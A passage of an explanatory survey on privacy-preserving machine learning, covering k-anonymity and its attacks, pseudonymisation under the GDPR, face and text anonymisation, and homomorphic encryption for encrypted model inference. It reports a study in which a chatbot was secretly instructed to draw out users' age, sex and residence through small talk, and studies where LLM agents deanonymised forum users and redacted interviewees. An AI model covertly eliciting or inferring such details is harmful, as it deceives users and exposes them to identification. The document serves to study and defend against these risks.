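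Published attacks on patient data remain rare. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few that they had to include attacks on other kinds of data. But a curious coordinator has no reason to publish an attack, so this is little evidence of how often coordinators attempt them. El Emam and colleagues, for example, repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find his customers in a cancer registry.

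Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, argue mathematically that if k records have the same quasi-identifiers, an attacker who knows all of them picks the right record with probability 1/k. They attribute the success of a well-known attack on credit-card records to crude coarsening, which treated each attribute separately and used ranges fixed in advance. They also tested k-anonymity on a synthetic version of the records of nearly 4 million Californian hospital patients. Before anonymisation, an attacker who knew every quasi-identifier could single out 75% of the patients. Afterwards, the attacker could identify none with certainty. The 1/k limit is sound, but it applies only to picking out a person's record. Ana's diagnosis leaked although nobody could tell which record was hers, and Sánchez and colleagues recommend t-closeness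 for that problem.

Defenders have also challenged particular attacks. Researchers at the US Census Bureau said they could rebuild individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census and then identify 179 million people. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) replies that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, and that each one attaches different identities to the records. If that is right, an attacker with only one reconstruction can't tell which of its names are correct.

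Cohen argues that k-anonymity can fail to protect people even if the curator treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier, a precaution its defenders assume is enough. The argument relies on the fact that a good anonymiser hides no more than it must. Suppose k is 2, and the published table hides whether either of two matching people is old. If both were old, or neither was, the anonymiser could have left the value in place and the records would still have matched. So one of them is old and the other is not, and a reader can restore one record of each kind.

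Cohen calls this downcoding. He proves that for some kinds of data with many attributes, every anonymiser that generalises by a fixed hierarchy and hides no more than necessary is vulnerable to it. In one version of the proof, the attacker recovers finer values for at least three-eighths of the attributes in a constant fraction of the records. But Cohen chose the data distributions and hierarchies to make the proof work, and he has not tried the attack on real software. To his knowledge, none of the common free packages is guaranteed to hide no more than necessary.

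His other attack used real data. Harvard and MIT had published the records of 476,532 students who used the online-course platform EdX, anonymised with k = 5 under the supervision of experts and lawyers. The team had anonymised 17 overlapping sets of attributes separately. When Cohen combined them, 33,925 students were unique, or 9,125 after he allowed for missing answers. Using a $119.95 LinkedIn subscription, he searched for 135 especially exposed students and matched three. He is 90 to 95% confident in the matches, which he couldn't confirm because an ethics board had forbidden him to contact the students. All three had failed to finish a course, which their LinkedIn profiles didn't mention.

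The attack had a modest success rate, three out of 135, even though it chose the easiest targets. This refutes the claim that expert anonymisation never fails in practice, but it does not show that most students were at risk.

A more recent defence relies more on restricting access than on altering the data. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that the literature describes no additional re-identification methods for data in a secure environment that admits only approved researchers and prevents linking with other sources. This suits a hospital that shares records with outsiders, but it offers little protection against a coordinator, which runs the environment itself and can bring in any other source.

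### Grouping records without a trusted curator

Grouping similar records requires someone who can see them all, and participants don't trust the coordinator to do it. A trusted proxy could collect the records, group them and pass on the result. Zheng and colleagues object that the proxy is a single point of failure. It also holds everything the participants wanted to keep from the coordinator. A proxy makes more sense where one already exists, such as when a clinic holds its patients' readings and wants an outside company to train a model.

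Participants can also coarsen their own values by a fixed rule before sending them. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023), in *From Principle to Practice*, designed such rules for a collector that may be honest but curious. Choosing a rule requires a small sample of full records, and about 3% of the data was enough. For predicting employment from US census data, one rule reduced 196 values across 16 attributes to 34. It put everyone aged 20 to 63 into one bracket and did not need ten of the attributes, including race and ancestry. The classifier's error rate rose by only 0.01. An attacker trying to reconstruct the original values was wrong 23% of the time, little better than the 27.5% error from always guessing the most common value.

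A fixed rule cannot guarantee that anyone else shares a participant's combination of brackets, and she cannot tell from her own record whether anyone does. Under a similar rule with 33 values, Staab and colleagues found 44 combinations that each belonged to only one of 223,531 people. They also found that an attacker with two versions of the same people's records, coarsened by different rules, could reconstruct more than from either version alone. A coordinator that changes its questionnaire from year to year would routinely collect such versions.

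### Anonymous networks and re-linked records

Coarsening a record does little to protect the participant if the record arrives from their home internet address. An anonymous network hides the sender. In onion routing, which the Tor network uses, the sender's device wraps a message in several layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and learns only where the message last came from and where it goes next. In a mix network, a relay also waits to collect messages from many senders, then shuffles them and sends them on together. If ten wearers' messages leave one mix in the same batch, the coordinator's uncertainty about who sent a particular message is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

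This protection delays messages, which is acceptable for training data that can wait overnight but not for a fall alarm. At inference, the network must also return the answer without exposing the participant. If the app requires the participant to log in, the login identifies her regardless of the route the message took.

The coordinator can use timing to re-link messages that the network has separated. If a wearer's device uploads her run at 6:40 every weekday, and the network forwards messages immediately, the coordinator can recognise her uploads by their timing. Random delays and large batches make this pattern harder to detect, but they don't hide values that repeat across records. A height of 193 cm or an unusual resting heart rate can connect one day's record to the next, and each new record adds detail about the same person. The review *Anonymization* describes more general profiling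 attacks, which model a person's behaviour and can, for example, link location traces from different periods.

Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, tested this with wearable data from a US health survey. They trained a classifier on the activity of 4,720 adults from Monday to Wednesday, totalled over 20-minute intervals, and tested whether it could recognise the same people on Thursday and Friday. It identified 94.9% of them using activity and six demographic attributes, such as age, income and country of birth. It identified about 81% using the demographic attributes alone and about 6% using activity alone.

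So most of the risk came from the demographic attributes, which a wearable system can often do without. The 6% achieved from coarse movement totals alone is still about 280 times the rate of random guessing. Making finer signals such as electrocardiograms coarse enough to form groups would remove the detail they are collected for.

### Effects on classifier accuracy

Generalising quasi-identifiers reduces a model's accuracy only when the model needs them as features. *k-Anonymity in Practice* (2021) tested the worst case, in which every feature is a quasi-identifier. It combined four anonymisation algorithms with four kinds of classifier on four datasets, and raised k from 2 to 100. It measured performance by the F₁ score, which is high only when a classifier finds most of the cases in a category and raises few false alarms.

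On 45,222 census records, used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, three of the four algorithms caused almost no loss, even at high k. On 830 mammography records, the losses were moderate at lower k, but from k = 59 two of the algorithms lost between 18 and 58%, and one combination did no better than always predicting the more common outcome. Table size probably explains much of the difference. At k = 59, 830 records can form at most 14 groups, whereas the census table can form more than 450 even at k = 100.

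Performance also depended on the algorithm and the classifier. The OLA algorithm gave erratic results, with sudden drops after small increases in k. Classifiers built from many decision trees performed best on generalised data. On Californian housing data, where the curator had to blur longitude and latitude, a linear classifier failed almost completely while the tree-based ones remained usable.

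### When pseudonymised data is personal data

Pseudonymised data replaces names with codes, and someone keeps the key that links them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers only personal data, so whether it covers coded records held by a coordinator without the key depends on whether they count as personal data in that coordinator's hands. In 2019, Rocher and colleagues could still describe pseudonymous data simply as within the law's scope.

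The EU Court of Justice gave a more qualified answer in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about the transfer.

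The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no means reasonably likely to identify the people, including by cross-checking with other sources, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the duty to inform people depends on the collecting organisation's position when it collects the data. The board could identify who wrote the comments, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient, even if the comments were not personal data for Deloitte.

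A clinic that sends coded heart-rate traces to a cloud company therefore keeps its own legal duties. The law may not apply to the company's handling of those traces, but only if the company can't find out whose they are. A coordinator that also holds its users' accounts, payment details or internet addresses will struggle to show that. The linkage results also matter, because a method is easier to call "reasonably likely" to be used now that it needs an AI agent or a $120 subscription instead of a specialist.

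In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The Commission could also set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they said went beyond the Court's case law and would narrow the concept of personal data. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

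## Anonymising text and faces

The methods for tables coarsen whichever columns could identify someone, but photographs and messages have no such columns. Treating each pixel of a portrait as a column and coarsening it can achieve very little, because identity lies in how thousands of pixels relate, not in any single one. Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, reduced every pixel from 256 shades of grey to black or white. At one setting, a recogniser trained on such images still identified everyone. Messages are even harder to anonymise, because a reader can infer facts that none of the words state.

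### Averaging similar faces

Newton and colleagues proposed k-same, which applies k-anonymity to whole faces. It starts from a set of aligned portraits with one picture per person:

1. Pick a face and find the k most similar faces in the set, counting the face itself.
2. Average them pixel by pixel.
3. Publish k copies of the average in place of the k originals, and take the originals out of the set.
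4. Repeat with the remaining faces. When fewer than 2k are left, average all of them together.

If Γ₁ to Γₖ are the pixel values of the k faces, each of them becomes

(1/k) Σⱼ Γⱼ

If k faces are replaced with identical copies of a single face, no recogniser, existing or future, can link a published face to the right original with a probability above 1/k. Because the copies are identical, a recogniser gives them all the same name, which is right for at most one.

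As with tables, the limit doesn't protect attributes that the whole group shares. If the k most similar faces all belong to elderly men, the average shows an elderly man. *IdentityDP* (2021) points to further problems. The proof assumes that each person appears once in a fixed set, which is untrue of video or of a phone that uploads new pictures every day. Slight misalignments between the faces also leave double outlines. Like k-anonymity, k-same needs a trusted curator.

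A participant could avoid the curator by averaging her face with k − 1 faces from a separate background set. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) used this variant in *Fantômas* so that they could process several pictures of the same person. But the 1/k proof doesn't apply to it. A coordinator that had the background set and worked out which faces went into a pixel average could subtract them and recover hers.

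### Recognisers that adapt to masks and blurring

Simpler alterations, such as a black bar over the eyes, look convincing to people. They also defeat a recogniser that compares altered pictures with ordinary ones. A better-prepared attacker makes the same alteration to its own pictures and retrains the recogniser on them. Newton and colleagues compared the two attacks on sets of 200 faces:

| Alteration | Ordinary recogniser | Retrained recogniser |
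|---|---|---|
| Bar over the eyes | 2% | 100% |
| Mask over eyes and nose | 1% | 100% |
| Pixelation | 99% | 100% |
| Whole face blacked out | 0% | 0% |

The last column overstates the attacker's success, because the recogniser was matching altered copies of the same photographs. With two photographs taken minutes apart, it recognised little more than 70% of people even without any alteration. Still, a bar over the eyes clearly leaves plenty of recognisable features visible.

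Todt and colleagues tested blurring, which Newton and colleagues had not, and used a different attack. They trained a neural network to undo alterations, using pairs of altered and original pictures of 4,500 people. Then they restored pictures of 300 other people and gave them to standard recognisers. Of 15 alterations, 11 were at least partly reversible, including blurring, which mixes neighbouring pixels without removing all the detail.

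The restoration became less accurate the more the blur in the training pictures differed from the blur under attack. This is a small obstacle for a coordinator that supplies the app, because it knows the app's settings. The coordinator may not need photographs of real people either, since a network trained on computer-generated faces worked nearly as well against most of the alterations.

Very heavy blurring can anonymise faces. In *Graph-based Generative Face Anonymisation with Pose Preservation* (2021), blurring and coarse pixelation gave lower re-identification rates than any of the generated faces. But they also made it hard for software to detect the faces, so such pictures are of little use for training a model on faces.

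Hiding the face may not be enough to anonymise a picture that shows the rest of the person. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found that blurring faces had a surprisingly small effect on systems that match pictures of whole people.

### Replacing faces with generated ones

Newer methods use a generative model to draw a different face, ideally with the same pose and expression. In *CIAGAN* (2020), the reported identification rate fell from more than 70% to between 1 and 1.5%. In *NullFace* (2025), it was about 0.1% and rose only to about 0.3% after an attempt to reverse the replacement.

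Generated faces also resisted the restoration attack better than blurred ones. Todt and colleagues never got above 15% accuracy on generated or k-same faces, but 15% would still be a serious leak, because guessing among 300 candidates would succeed only 0.3% of the time. For both generators they tested, an attack worked better if it skipped the restoration and gave the recogniser altered pictures of each candidate for comparison.

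*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a broader comparison. It tested 12 methods against three modern recognisers, without retraining the recognisers, which were set to accept one stranger in a thousand as a match. Three methods hid 93 to 96% of faces, seven hid at most 27%, and two hid none. Of the three successful methods, only CIAGAN was generative. The other two add noise calculated to mislead recognisers. Critics cited by Todt and colleagues object that such noise stops working when new recognisers arrive, which would let a coordinator that keeps the pictures identify the faces later.

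The results for one generative method, G²Face, are hard to reconcile. According to *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025), standard recognisers matched only 0.1 to 1.1% of faces anonymised with G²Face to the originals. In Wei and colleagues' test, it was among the seven methods that hid at most 27% of faces, so recognisers still matched at least 73%. Both tests allowed the same rate of false matches. They used different photographs, and perhaps different settings, but the gap seems too large for the photographs alone to explain.

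CIAGAN also changed much more than identity. Wei and colleagues compared the output of analysis software before and after the replacement, on a scale where 1 means no change. CIAGAN scored 0.53 for facial expression and 0.08 for the positions of features such as the eyes and mouth.

In video, tiny changes in skin colour also reveal the pulse. Most of the generative methods destroyed this signal, and the two that best preserved it did not hide anyone's identity. Losing the pulse is a problem for a remote clinic that wants to measure heart rate, but it adds protection when someone only wants a model to recognise gestures.

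### Masking names, places and dates in text

The usual way to anonymise text is to run software that detects names, places, dates and similar items, and masks whatever it finds. Suppose Mira sends this message to a health chatbot:

> I'm Mira Holt, 34, from Port Ellery. Since 12 May my resting pulse has been up by 10 beats. I play the cello in the island's only opera orchestra, and at antenatal class they told me to stop carrying it upstairs.

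A tool that masks names, places, dates and numbers might return:

> I'm XXX, XX, from XXX. Since XXX my resting pulse has been up by XX beats. I play the cello in the island's only opera orchestra, and at antenatal class they told me to stop carrying it upstairs.

The message still reveals that the writer is pregnant, and therefore roughly how old she is. An island with one opera orchestra has few cellists, and the orchestra's website may well list them. But the tool has deleted how much her pulse changed, which a doctor would want to know.

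Language models made it cheap to pick up such clues. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight attributes, such as age, income and location. It was right 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers had labelled the profiles themselves by reading the comments and sometimes searching the web, so the scores measure agreement with their labels, some of which may have been wrong.

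After a commercial tool from Microsoft masked the comments, removing every place name it detected, GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from 86%. Masking helped most in the easiest cases, where a comment stated the attribute outright, and accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. In the hardest cases, of which there were few, it fell only from 69% to 62%. A tool that detects names misses clues such as local slang or a habit peculiar to one city.

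### Rewriting with a language model

The same ability to infer can serve as a defence. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, had one model attack a text and another repair it:

1. The first model tries to infer the author's attributes and explains which clues it used.
2. The second model rewrites those passages, by removing the clues or making them more general.
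3. The first model attacks the new version, and the two continue until it can infer nothing more or a set number of rounds is over.

On 426 of the Reddit profiles, an attacker using GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of attributes from the original comments and 66.3% after masking with Microsoft's tool. The share fell to 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without the explanations, five rounds protected the commenters less than two rounds with them.

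Rewriting removed specific facts more reliably than general ones. After three rounds of rewriting, the attacker named the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still named the right country in 46.1%. Some of its remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, it may guess that an author who discusses lipstick is a woman, even after the rewriter has removed every direct sign of gender.

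Fifty people who rated samples also preferred the rewritten texts to the masked ones. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the original meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for masked texts. Each round of rewriting cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

Unlike k-same, rewriting doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the attacker's success. These tests used GPT-4 as the attacker, and models have become much more capable since. Staab and colleagues also measured only whether an attacker could infer attributes from a fixed list. A rewriter that looks only for age, sex and income might leave in the mention of Mira's orchestra, even though it narrows the search for her more than any of those attributes.

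### Matching accounts to people

An attacker can use such details to look for the person directly. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

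The agent could name someone or abstain. It correctly named 226 people, or 67% of all users (its recall), and wrongly named 25, so 90% of its answers were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were easy targets, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are probably careless about other clues too.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on text redacted to protect real people. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the researchers selected 33 who had talked about their past research. The agent suggested names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right, though they couldn't confirm this. The scientists' descriptions of their projects were probably enough to find their publications.

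For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed procedure. A language model summarises each account, and a second program converts the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together for similar people. Another model then picks the best match from the 100 closest candidates, and a stronger model checks that match and gives it a confidence rating. An attacker can reduce false identifications by accepting only the matches with the highest ratings.

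Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, this procedure searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts, while an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method found 0.1%. Searching for similar summaries without using models to compare the candidates found only 4.4% at the same precision.

The procedure did much worse when it had less information. Lermen and colleagues divided each Reddit user's activity into two profiles, one from a general film forum and one from several specialised ones, and kept only the user's opinions of films. At 99% precision, the procedure matched the profiles of 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, it matched the profiles of 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts rarely and on one subject is therefore still fairly hard to find.

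### Removing personal details from prompts

When people use a hosted language model, its operator is the coordinator and receives every prompt in readable form. A program on the user's device can remove personal details before sending the prompt. The simplest kind replaces each name with a placeholder, then restores the names in the answer. This should reduce the quality of the answer very little when it doesn't depend on who the people are, as when the user wants help with a letter's grammar.

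Mira's question is more difficult. A cautious rewriter might send:

> My resting pulse has gone up by about 10 beats since spring. Should I avoid carrying heavy things upstairs?

The operator can no longer trace her through an orchestra. But pregnancy commonly raises the resting pulse, so an answer that doesn't account for it may worry her needlessly or omit advice she needs. The rewrite could leave out the cello and the island without making the answer worse, but it needed to keep the pregnancy. Good rewriting therefore means considering which details the question needs as well as the privacy risk.

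The readers' ratings are an indirect measure of how much a prompt loses. With Staab and colleagues' method, the average score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. They didn't measure whether a model gives worse answers to the rewritten text, and an average can hide large differences between prompts. Losing a little meaning is harmless in most prompts but ruins the answer if the missing detail was essential.

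If the rewriter is a hosted model, its operator sees the original message. Staab and colleagues found that the open model Llama 3.1 70B, which users can run on their own hardware, came close to GPT-4. But a model of that size needs far more memory than a phone has. Across five sizes of Qwen, another open model, each larger version protected the text better for the same loss of quality.

A rewriter that checks one prompt at a time can also miss identifying details that accumulate over months. One prompt may mention rehearsals, another a ferry timetable and a third a due date. The operator can combine these details if they come from the same account, much as each additional film helps an attacker. Lermen and colleagues suggest that model providers could watch for attempts to identify people, but this doesn't protect users when the provider is the curious party.

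An operator could go further and have its chatbot ask for the missing details. Staab and colleagues simulated this with a friendly chatbot secretly instructed to find out each user's age, sex and place of residence. Other models played the users and were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. An honest-but-curious operator would not give its chatbot such instructions, but a user would have trouble telling the chatbot's questions from small talk.

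## Computing on encrypted data

A chatbot has to know that Mira is pregnant to answer her question properly, so rewriting cannot hide this from an operator that reads her prompt. Homomorphic encryption lets the operator compute on a prompt without reading it. Rovida (2025), in *Homomorphic encryption*, gives the basic property as

a + b = dec(enc(a) + enc(b))

where enc encrypts and dec decrypts. The participant encrypts a and b, the coordinator adds the ciphertexts, and the participant decrypts the sum with a key that never leaves her device. A fully homomorphic scheme also allows multiplication, for as many steps as the computation needs.

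### A toy scheme

Take whole numbers modulo 101, so that counting starts again at 0 after 100, and let the secret key s be 5. To encrypt a bit, the participant picks a random number a and a small error e, and sends the pair (a, b), where

b = a × s + 50 × bit + e (mod 101)

To decrypt, she computes b − a × s. A result near 50 means 1. A result near 0 or 100 means 0, since the numbers wrap around from 99 to 0.

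Suppose she sends bit 1 as (20, 51) and bit 0 as (7, 34). The first pair gives 51 − 20 × 5 = −49, which is 52 modulo 101, so its error is 2. The second gives 34 − 7 × 5 = −1, so its error is −1. The coordinator adds the pairs and gets (27, 85). The participant computes 85 − 27 × 5 = −50, which is 51 modulo 101. This is close to 50, so the sum decrypts to 1. Two encrypted 1s would give about 100, which is close to 0 modulo 101, so their sum would decrypt to 0. The scheme therefore adds bits modulo 2.

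The errors keep the key secret. Without them, bit 0 would be sent as (7, 35), and a coordinator that guessed the bit could divide 35 by 7 to find the key. With errors, each pair gives the coordinator only an approximate equation. The coordinator could still try all 101 keys of the toy scheme, but the key in a real scheme consists of hundreds or thousands of secret numbers. Finding them from approximate equations is the "learning with errors" problem, or LWE. Cryptographers class it as a lattice problem because it amounts to finding a nearby point in a regular grid with very many dimensions. Most schemes for machine learning use a variant, Ring-LWE, which arranges the numbers as coefficients of polynomials to make encryption faster and more compact.

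### Noise, multiplication and bootstrapping

When the coordinator adds ciphertexts, it also adds their errors. In the example, the errors 2 and −1 happened to partly cancel out. But thirteen encrypted 0s with an error of 2 each have a total error of 26, which is closer to 50 than to 0, so the sum wrongly decrypts to 1.

Multiplication makes the errors, or noise, grow much faster. In an example from Sunscreen's *An Intro to Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Engineers*, multiplying a product with a noise of 200 by another ciphertext with a noise of 10 gives a result with a noise of 2,000, which even the holder of the key can no longer decrypt.

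Recent systems for encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that controls the growth of errors by rescaling. It stores each number as a scaled whole number. With a scale of 1,000, the numbers 1.5 and 2 become 1,500 and 2,000. Small errors might change these to 1,502 and 2,003, whose product is 3,008,506. Dividing by 1,000 restores the scale and gives about 3,008.5, which represents 3.0085 instead of 3. The division also shrinks the modulus by a factor of 1,000, so each multiplication leaves the ciphertext with less room for further ones.

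The limit therefore applies to multiplicative depth, the largest number of multiplications that must follow one another. Computing x⁸ by squaring three times has a depth of three, while computing it by multiplying by x seven times in a row has a depth of seven.

When a ciphertext has no room for more multiplications, the coordinator can use bootstrapping, which runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same value with room for more multiplications. In CKKS, it also adds a little more approximation error. One bootstrapping operation takes 18.8 milliseconds on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU), according to *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A large model needs many of these operations.

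### How encrypted inference works

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, describe a system in which the server holds the language model in plain form and the user holds the only secret key. One request runs as follows:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, and encrypts them.
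2. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers by its own readable weights. In the attention layers, where the model relates tokens to one another, it also has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts.
3. It replaces every function that is not a polynomial with an approximation, and bootstraps when a ciphertext runs out of room.
4. It returns an encrypted result, which the user's device decrypts.

In step 1, the device packs many numbers into each ciphertext. A CKKS ciphertext of the size Fan and colleagues use has 32,768 slots, and one operation acts on all of them at once. But an operation cannot directly combine numbers in different slots, so the server must rotate them. To add up the slots (3, 1, 4, 2), it rotates them by two places to get (4, 2, 3, 1) and adds the two versions, which gives (7, 3, 7, 3). It then rotates this result by one place and adds again, so every slot contains 10.

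The order of the numbers in the slots greatly affects running time, because one layer's output may not be in the order the next layer needs, and rearranging it takes time. Fan and colleagues compared their layout with an adaptation of THOR, an earlier system, on the same model and GPU. The THOR adaptation took 1,651.9 seconds and theirs took 366.4. Much of the gain came from preparing each weight once for several ciphertexts instead of once for each.

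### Polynomial substitutes

Neural networks put an activation function between layers, and most such functions involve exponentials, division or comparison. Homomorphic encryption offers only addition and multiplication, so designers fit a polynomial to the function over the range of inputs they expect. A wider range or a smaller permitted error requires a higher-degree polynomial, which uses more multiplicative depth.

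Language models make this harder because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest, which widens the range needed for all of them. Fan and colleagues use two existing remedies. A fixed public prefix before the prompt absorbs one kind of extreme value, and a rotation built into the weights spreads the other kind over many coordinates. They choose the ranges from sample text and add a safety margin, but a later prompt could still produce values outside those ranges.

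Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares that sum to 1, gets special treatment. The server first computes it on scores shrunk by repeated halving, where a low-degree polynomial is accurate enough, and then doubles the scores back up with the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

The division needs another polynomial, but each round is much easier to approximate than an exponential over the whole range.

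Fan and colleagues added random errors to an unencrypted copy of the model to see how much error it could tolerate. They allowed its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to rise by at most 0.001. This let them cut the average degree of the polynomials approximating one activation function from 64 to 23, which reduced the computing time for that part of a layer only from 4.30 to 3.98 seconds. They point out that the random errors only stand in for those of a real polynomial, so the test does not establish the encrypted model's accuracy.

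### From CryptoNets to language models

Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues made encrypted neural networks widely known in 2016 with CryptoNets, which recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. They avoided bootstrapping by keeping the network shallow, and used x² as the activation function. Each ciphertext held the same pixel from 4,096 images, so a single PC could process all of them together in 250 seconds, or about 59,000 images an hour. A participant with only one image still had to wait 250 seconds.

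Image models have since grown far beyond this. In 2025, the Orion compiler of Ebel, Garimella and Reagen ran an object detector with 139 million parameters on encrypted images. Recent work on speed has concentrated on transformers, the type of network behind language models. You and colleagues built a compiler that divides an encrypted computation among several GPUs. They tested it on BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, and on Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with 128 encrypted tokens as Llama's input:

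| Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | one H100 | 15.0 s |
| BERT-Base | eight H100s | 4.94 s |
| Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 94.5 s |
| Llama-3-8B | eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Llama-3-8B | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |

On a single A100, an older GPU, BERT-Base took 24.6 seconds, compared with the 602 seconds reported for THOR. This is rapid progress, but the Llama times cover only processing a prompt of about a hundred words. Generating an answer requires further encrypted computation for every token. Without encryption, an H100 processes such a prompt in a small fraction of a second.

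Adding GPUs shortens the wait but increases the total GPU time per request. One RTX PRO 6000 takes 85.3 seconds to process the Llama prompt, whereas eight working together take 21.6 seconds, or about 173 seconds of GPU time. The GPUs spend part of that time exchanging data. On eight RTX 4090s, which have slower connections, a bootstrapping operation took exactly as long as on one.

Memory is another constraint. Fan and colleagues' system used 58.9 GiB of one H100's 80 GB. According to *AEGIS* (2026), the overhead comes from the encrypted values, the keys the server needs for rotations, multiplication and bootstrapping, and weights prepared in advance. Preparing the weights this way takes up memory but saves time, reducing one BERT calculation from 354 to 270 seconds.

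Engineers are also adapting the hardware. You et al. cite earlier accelerators built on custom and reprogrammable chips. *FHECore* (2026) proposes changes to GPU design, and *AscendFHE* (2026) brings homomorphic encryption to Huawei's Ascend processors.

A data owner who does some of the computation can avoid polynomial approximations. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), the server computes the linear steps on ciphertexts and returns the intermediate results. The data owner decrypts them, computes the nonlinear functions exactly, and sends back new ciphertexts. However, the owner must stay online and sees intermediate values that may reveal something about the model. Other protocols combine encryption with secret sharing, which splits each value among several parties.

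### Training on encrypted data

The earliest systems trained very simple classifiers on encrypted data. Jiang and colleagues cite one that used linear means and Fisher's linear discriminant, which both draw straight boundaries between categories. Zheng and colleagues explain that homomorphic encryption suited linear methods because it required polynomials of limited degree. They reported in 2019 that homomorphic encryption made training at least ten times slower.

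Bootstrapping removes the limit on depth, but deeper computations still take more computing. Depth grows throughout training because training passes over the data many times and each update builds on the last. The coordinator also can't see the labels, the current parameters or whether the model is improving.

Encrypting only the last layer's training is much more practical. In HETAL, a system published in 2023 by Lee, Lee and colleagues, the participant's device runs a public model on each record and encrypts the resulting features. The server trains a classifier on the encrypted features. Training took 567 to 3,442 seconds on five standard datasets, with about the same accuracy as unencrypted training. To decide when to stop, the server sends encrypted predictions to the participant, who decrypts them and checks the error. The design works only if the public model already extracts useful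 features, which is more likely for photographs than for signals from an unusual sensor.

### Why ciphertexts are so large

Jiang and colleagues' figure of 65,536 bytes for an encrypted four-byte integer comes from one scheme's default settings, in which a ciphertext has 4,096 coefficients of 16 bytes each. A single integer takes up the whole ciphertext. If the same ciphertext could hold 4,096 integers, each would take up 16 bytes, and a megabyte of data would grow to about 4 MB instead of 16.4 GB.

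Packing helps less when the ciphertext must also have room for a deep computation. With Fan and colleagues' settings, a ciphertext with all its room unused takes up about 37 MB. Even with all 32,768 slots filled, that is more than 1,000 bytes per number. A participant can send a smaller ciphertext with less room and have the server restore the room by bootstrapping, which saves bandwidth but takes more computing time. Packing also helps less when there is too little data to fill the slots. If a wearer sends 100 heart-rate readings, nearly all the slots are empty, but the ciphertext is the same size as a full one.

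### Keys for many participants

A participant who only wants her own prediction can keep the key to herself. Combining data from many people is harder, because adding ciphertexts made with different keys doesn't give a useful result. Giving everyone the same key solves that problem, but it protects their data only if nobody colludes with the coordinator.

Multi-key schemes let each participant choose their own key. In the toy scheme, Ana has the key 5 and sends bit 1 as (20, 51), while Ben has the key 9 and sends bit 0 as (3, 28). The coordinator adds the second numbers but keeps the first numbers separate, which gives (20, 3, 79). Decryption needs both keys. The calculation is 79 − 20 × 5 − 3 × 9 = −48, which is 53 modulo 101, so the sum is 1. The combined ciphertext gets longer with every participant, which makes basic multi-key schemes awkward for thousands of phones.

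Threshold schemes keep the ciphertext short by splitting one secret key among the parties. If Ana holds 2 and Ben holds 3, they can create a public key for the secret key 5, the sum of their shares, without either of them learning that sum. A public key can be just a list of encrypted 0s. To encrypt a bit, anyone can add up a random selection from the list and add 50 if the bit is 1.

To decrypt (27, 85), Ana contributes 27 × 2 = 54 and Ben contributes 27 × 3 = 81. Subtracting both from 85 gives −50, which is 51 modulo 101, as before. But anyone who sees Ana's 54 can divide it by 27 to find her share of the key, so real schemes add noise to each contribution.

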